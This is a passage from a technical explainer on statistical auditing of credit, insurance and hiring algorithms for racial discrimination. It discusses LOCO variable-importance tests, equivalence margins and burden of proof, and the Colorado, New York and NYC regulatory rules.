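The exact sign test no longer applies, because the Δs share models and depend on each other. The interval is valid only in large samples, and Gan and colleagues warn that it can't automatically be used as a test. The quantity it estimates depends on the training data and is not exactly zero for an irrelevant feature. In their simulations, this quantity was usually slightly negative, but it could be positive if the irrelevant feature was correlated with a relevant one. When that correlation was 0.5, minipatch LOCO and several other methods flagged the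 irrelevant feature more often than the intended 10%.

Minipatches can also hide a real effect. Suppose the direct lender's form has only income and race, which contribute 900 and 225 to the variance of the scores, and each small model gets one of the two. The full average then captures half of each effect, so its mean squared error is (900 + 225)/4, or about 281. Without race, only the income models remain, and they capture income completely, so the error is 225. The minipatch LOCO value is 225 − 281 = −56, although the ordinary LOCO value is +225.

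This agrees with a formula that Gan and colleagues derive for linear regression with independent features. When the patches are small, a feature's value is positive only if its squared coefficient is larger than the average for the other features. For 20 features, four per patch, equal-sized groups and a score variance of 2,500, the formula gives race a negative value if the lender deducts less than about 21 points. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) also notes that the target depends on the patch sizes and the type of small model, so two auditors who choose different patch sizes are testing different claims.

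Two papers from September 2026 make the patches adaptive. Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, first give every feature the same chance of entering a patch. After each round, features with higher LOCO values get a higher chance in the next, up to a cap. The method selects the features whose final chance is more than half the cap. It gives no p-values, and its main theory assumes independent features, which is unrealistic for race on a loan form. *LOCO-AdaMP* uses the same sampling but adds confidence intervals in the last round. It proves that these intervals have the right coverage in large samples of independent records, for squared error and under conditions on the ensemble's stability.

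Both papers use a separate random draw to decide whether each feature enters a patch, instead of filling a fixed number of places. Leaving out race then hardly changes how often income appears, which largely removes the negative values in the linear example. But a feature with a weak effect may soon be sampled less often. *LOCO-AdaMP* reports that an irrelevant feature's low importance led to fewer appearances, which led to low importance again. The same could happen to race after an unlucky first round if the model makes only a small deduction for it.

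On the brain-tissue data, the adaptive ensemble's prediction error was about 20% to 30% lower than that of the other LOCO methods, and the ensemble flagged the same two genes in all ten subsets. This consistency is encouraging, but any two subsets shared about 70% of their records, and nobody knows for certain which genes matter.

All these methods, like the minipatch version of iLOCO from Little and colleagues, work only for an ensemble that the auditor builds. An auditor can't apply them to the lender's own formula, so the auditor must still argue that findings about the surrogate hold for the lender. The methods also assume independent records. In a log with 20 applicants per area, leaving out one applicant keeps 19 neighbours in the training data, so the auditor would have to leave out whole areas.

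## What a test result can certify for a regulator

Suppose an auditor has solved these sampling problems and tests the lender on 100 applicants. The excess error is positive for 54 of them, giving a p-value of 0.24, and the lender asks the regulator to certify that its scores don't rely on race. The regulator should refuse, because a count of 54 would be unsurprising whether knowing race improves the prediction for 50% of the population or 55%.

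A rejection is evidence against the specific null hypothesis tested. Rejecting the input null shows that the formula uses race, but rejecting the LOCO null shows only that one surrogate predicts better than another.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. The auditor has the burden of proof if the null is that the company complies, but if the null is that the company does not comply, the company has to produce enough evidence to reject it.

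Who bears the burden of proof affects how much data a company will want to release. A lender presumed innocent gains by releasing 100 records instead of 1,000, because the test has less power with fewer records. If the lender has to prove its innocence, it gains by releasing as many as it can.

Cen and Alur find this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. An employer may use automated hiring software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit must report selection rates by race, sex and combinations of the two, along with impact ratios, which compare those rates between groups. It must use enough historical records to be "statistically significant", and may use invented applications only if there are too few records. But the rules don't specify which hypothesis the auditor is testing. If the null hypothesis is that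 the tool complies, a fair tool can produce a significant result only through a false alarm, however many records the employer supplies. Cen and Alur also note that the law doesn't specify what period the records must cover, so an employer presumed compliant has a reason to release very few.

### Showing that an effect is small

No finite sample can show that race makes exactly no difference, because the true difference might be too small to detect. A company with the burden of proof therefore needs a margin, which is the largest effect the regulator will tolerate. In an equivalence test, the company must show that the effect lies within this margin. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above the margin and one to rule out equally large effects in the other direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely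 inside the margin. Drug regulators have long used this method to show that two medicines are equivalent, and Huang and Hooker propose it for pricing audits, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information.

For LOCO, only the upper limit matters, because a negative mean excess error means race didn't improve the surrogate's predictions. If the regulator sets a margin of 2 points, a lender passes if the whole confidence interval is below 2 and fails if it is entirely above 2.

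| Test applicants | Mean excess error | 90% interval | Ordinary test against zero | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | −1.0 to 2.2 | not significant | insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | significant | pass |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.3 | significant | insufficient information |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 3.6 | significant | fail |

The first two rows could describe the same lender. An ordinary test doesn't flag it with 100 applicants but does with 1,000, although the estimate is the same. An equivalence test is inconclusive with 100 applicants, but the lender passes with 1,000. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, a lender needs about 155 test applicants if the true mean is zero and about 620 if it is 1 point.

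A regulator may also want to avoid missing violations, and no single rule is best for every purpose. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, which prioritizes avoiding false accusations, from screening, which prioritizes missing few offenders. An auditor who is only screening might investigate every lender in the table except the one that passed.

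The interval for the mean is reliable only in large samples, and in smaller ones it can pass a lender that should fail. Suppose race changes the prediction for 2% of applicants, with an excess error of 125 points for each. The mean excess error is 2.5 points, which is above the margin. But 13% of samples of 100 applicants include nobody from the 2%, so every difference is zero and the lender passes. An exact interval for the median would avoid the large-sample approximation, but the lender would pass even more often because the median is zero.

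A lender that bears the burden of proof also has a reason to choose a bad learner. A learner that predicts the average score for everyone makes g and h identical, so every Δ is zero and even the direct lender passes. A regulator who accepts LOCO as evidence of compliance would have to specify the learner and the list of other features, and set a minimum accuracy for the surrogates. The regulator could also require the lender to add an artificial deduction to the logged scores, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with planted disparities, and show that the altered scores fail the test.

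Even with perfect surrogates, passing the test would not show that a lender's formula ignores race. The duplicate lender would pass at any margin because its customer code makes race redundant.

### Why a margin in prediction error says little about harm

A 2-point margin can permit a large deduction, depending on the sizes of the groups and how well the other features predict race. Suppose the surrogates are accurate and the test uses absolute errors. If the other features carry no information about race, the margin permits a deduction of about 4 points when the groups are equal in size and about 40 points when A = 1 for 5% of applicants. If the other features identify everyone's race with 99% certainty, it permits about 200 points.

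Excess error also doesn't indicate which group is disadvantaged, because a lender that adds 30 points for A = 1 has the same Δ as one that deducts 30. It doesn't measure how many people are refused loans as a result, either. A deduction of 40 points changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise score less than 40 points above the cut-off, and that might be anywhere from none of the group to half of it.

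Margins are easier to defend when they are stated in quantities that affect people, such as approval rates, premiums, or the share of decisions that change when race changes. If an auditor can query a deterministic model and flips race for 299 randomly drawn applicants without changing any decision, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that flipping race changes fewer than 1% of decisions.

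### Colorado's draft rule for life insurers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from unfair discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics, and from using external data or models that unfairly discriminate. External data include credit scores, shopping habits and home ownership. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a draft rule from September 2023, would require life insurers to test their approvals in four steps:

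1. Estimate each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, with a version of BISG.
2. Fit a logistic regression of approval on estimated race. The insurer may control for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. Stop if no group's approval rate differs significantly from that of white applicants at the 5% level, or if the significant differences are all smaller than 5 percentage points.
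4. Otherwise, test the individual variables.

The procedure for premiums is similar, with linear regression and a threshold of 5% of the average premium rate.

The draft sets a margin but doesn't require insurers to show that they are within it. Suppose a small insurer approves 340 of 400 white applicants and 14 of 20 Black applicants. The gap is 15 percentage points, but the logistic regression gives a p-value of 0.08, so testing stops. A 90% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 32 points, so the verdict under equivalence testing would be insufficient information.

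The variable test in step 4 is a version of the coefficient-shift test from the Illinois study. Like LOCO, it compares a model that includes race with one that leaves it out.

| Stage | Colorado draft | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Output to predict | The insurer's approvals or premiums | The model's outputs |
| Model without race | Regression on all external and traditional variables | Any learner, on features the auditor chooses |
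| Model with race | The same regression plus estimated race | The same learner plus race, recorded or estimated |
| Comparison | Coefficient of each external variable | Prediction errors on fresh records |
| Threshold | Any difference | Significance at a chosen level |
| Subject of the verdict | The external variable, and any model that uses it | What race adds to the predictions |

The phrase "any difference" is the draft's biggest problem. Adding race to a model fitted to real data almost always shifts every coefficient at least slightly, so an insurer that reached this stage would probably have to treat every external variable as unfairly discriminatory.

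Logistic regression can flag a variable as discriminatory even when it is unrelated to race. Suppose half of each racial group own their homes, so home ownership carries no information about race. An insurer approves 50% of non-owners and 90% of owners in one group, and 10% and 50% in the other. The coefficient on home ownership is 2.20 with race in the model and 1.69 without it, because averaging over two groups with different approval rates shrinks the coefficient. The draft would classify home ownership as unfairly discriminatory. LOCO would show that race improves the predictions, but would not classify home ownership either way.

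If premiums are an exact linear formula of the listed variables, the test misses redlining, as the shift test did for the postcode lender. If an insurer decides approvals by applying a cut-off to such a formula, the regression can separate approvals from refusals perfectly. Its best-fitting coefficients are then infinite, so the test has no finite coefficients to compare.

### The actuaries' objections

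The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim of the draft but objected to several parts of it. Its strongest objection seems to be that adding variables to a regression often changes the coefficients of those already in it. The Academy did not propose a threshold, but offered to help set one.

The Academy also warned that p-values shrink as samples grow, and that small insurers may have too few applicants of each race for a significant result. The 5-point threshold largely deals with the first concern, because a tiny gap at a huge insurer doesn't trigger further tests, but it doesn't help small insurers. The draft adds new applications each year, which would gradually increase the sample, but testing the growing file every year at the 5% level would raise the chance of a false alarm.

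Two more objections concern the inputs. Estimates of race can vary with the census the insurer uses and with whether it assigns each person to one group or uses probabilities. The permitted controls also omit health history, which life insurers have obvious reasons to consider. If health differs between groups, the first regression may find a gap that health explains. Controlling for health would remove that gap but would also hide any discrimination that works through health records. The regulator has to decide which differences an insurer may act on, and the Academy asked how it had chosen the permitted controls.

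### The rules now in force in Colorado

Colorado had not adopted a testing rule by June 2026. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) confirmed that no such rule existed and excused life insurers from describing their quantitative tests in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. The Division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the new version extends the waiver to car and health insurers and continues it for each type of insurance until the Division adopts a testing rule.

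The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption* extended a separate governance rule, which already covered life insurers, to car and health insurers from October 15, 2025. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that, from July 1, 2026, the newly covered companies must show evidence of compliance on request. They need documented principles and procedures, including procedures for testing, but the state has set no statistical standard for the tests to meet.

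In December 2026, Connecticut also proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026).

### New York's insurance circular

New York State's insurance regulator issued a circular letter on external data and AI in July 2024. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) describes a three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether its system has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If it finds initial evidence of such effects, it must find a legitimate explanation or change the system. Even if it has an explanation, it must look for a less discriminatory alternative and repeat the search at least once a year.

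Insurers must also check whether external data are correlated with protected classes, but the two law firms describe this duty differently. Mayer Brown reports that the final version dropped a requirement to demonstrate that the data are not a proxy, and asks insurers only to evaluate the correlation and consider whether they have a business need for the data. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, still say that insurers should demonstrate that the data are not an unlawful proxy. The difference matters because an insurer with few records could complete the evaluation but be unable to demonstrate that the data are not a proxy.

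The correlation check uses only the data, so a variable can fail it even if the insurer's formula gives that variable no weight. An insurer that checks one variable at a time would also miss complementary pairs such as the river and the savings society.

Alvarez and colleagues note that the circular sets no statistical thresholds. It suggests several measures, which can make the same disparity look small or large. If an insurer approves 95% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio of approval rates is 0.95 and the gap is 5 percentage points, but the odds of denial are 2.1 times as high for Black applicants. An insurer may end its assessment if it finds no initial evidence of an adverse effect, and without a threshold or a minimum sample size, a weak test could be enough to let it do so.

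LOCO could help with the search for alternatives. The insurer can refit its own model without a suspect variable, such as credit history, and check on fresh records how much worse the refitted model predicts claims. If the loss of accuracy is within a margin fixed in advance, the insurer would struggle to argue that it needs the variable. A margin in prediction error is appropriate here because the question is about accuracy. The insurer would also have to check that the refitted model reduces the disparity, since it might rely more heavily on other proxies.

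### Unlawful use and unlawful effect

According to Mayer Brown, New York's circular prohibits a model from using a protected class or being based on one in any way, and separately prohibits it from producing unjustified adverse effects. The first prohibition concerns how the model works, and the second concerns what happens to customers. The next table shows which null hypothesis is relevant to each kind of claim.

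| Claim | Relevant null | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The formula takes race as an input | Input null | Paired queries |
| Similar people of different races get different results | Conditional null, with X limited to what makes people similar | A conditional test, or LOCO with accurate surrogates |
| One group gets worse results overall | None of the three | Approval rates or average prices |
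| The company needs a suspect variable | LOCO null, for that variable and with claims as the response | Refitting without the variable |

The input null doesn't cover everything that "based in any way" might include. If an insurer chose which postcodes to penalise because of the race of the people who live there, changing race in a query wouldn't change the output, so evidence of the insurer's reason would have to come from documents or witnesses.

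The second claim requires a legal definition of who counts as similar. The postcode lender complies if similar people are those with the same income and postcode, but not if similarity depends on income alone. New York City's hiring law needs no such definition. Its audit compares selection rates without adjusting for anything else, so none of the three nulls corresponds to it.

Under Colorado's statute, Mayer Brown reports, the harm must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. No test of scores or prices alone can check this condition, because an auditor needs claims data to compare the gap in premiums with the gap in costs. None of the regressions in the 2023 draft includes claims, so an insurer could fail the draft test even if its prices matched its costs exactly.
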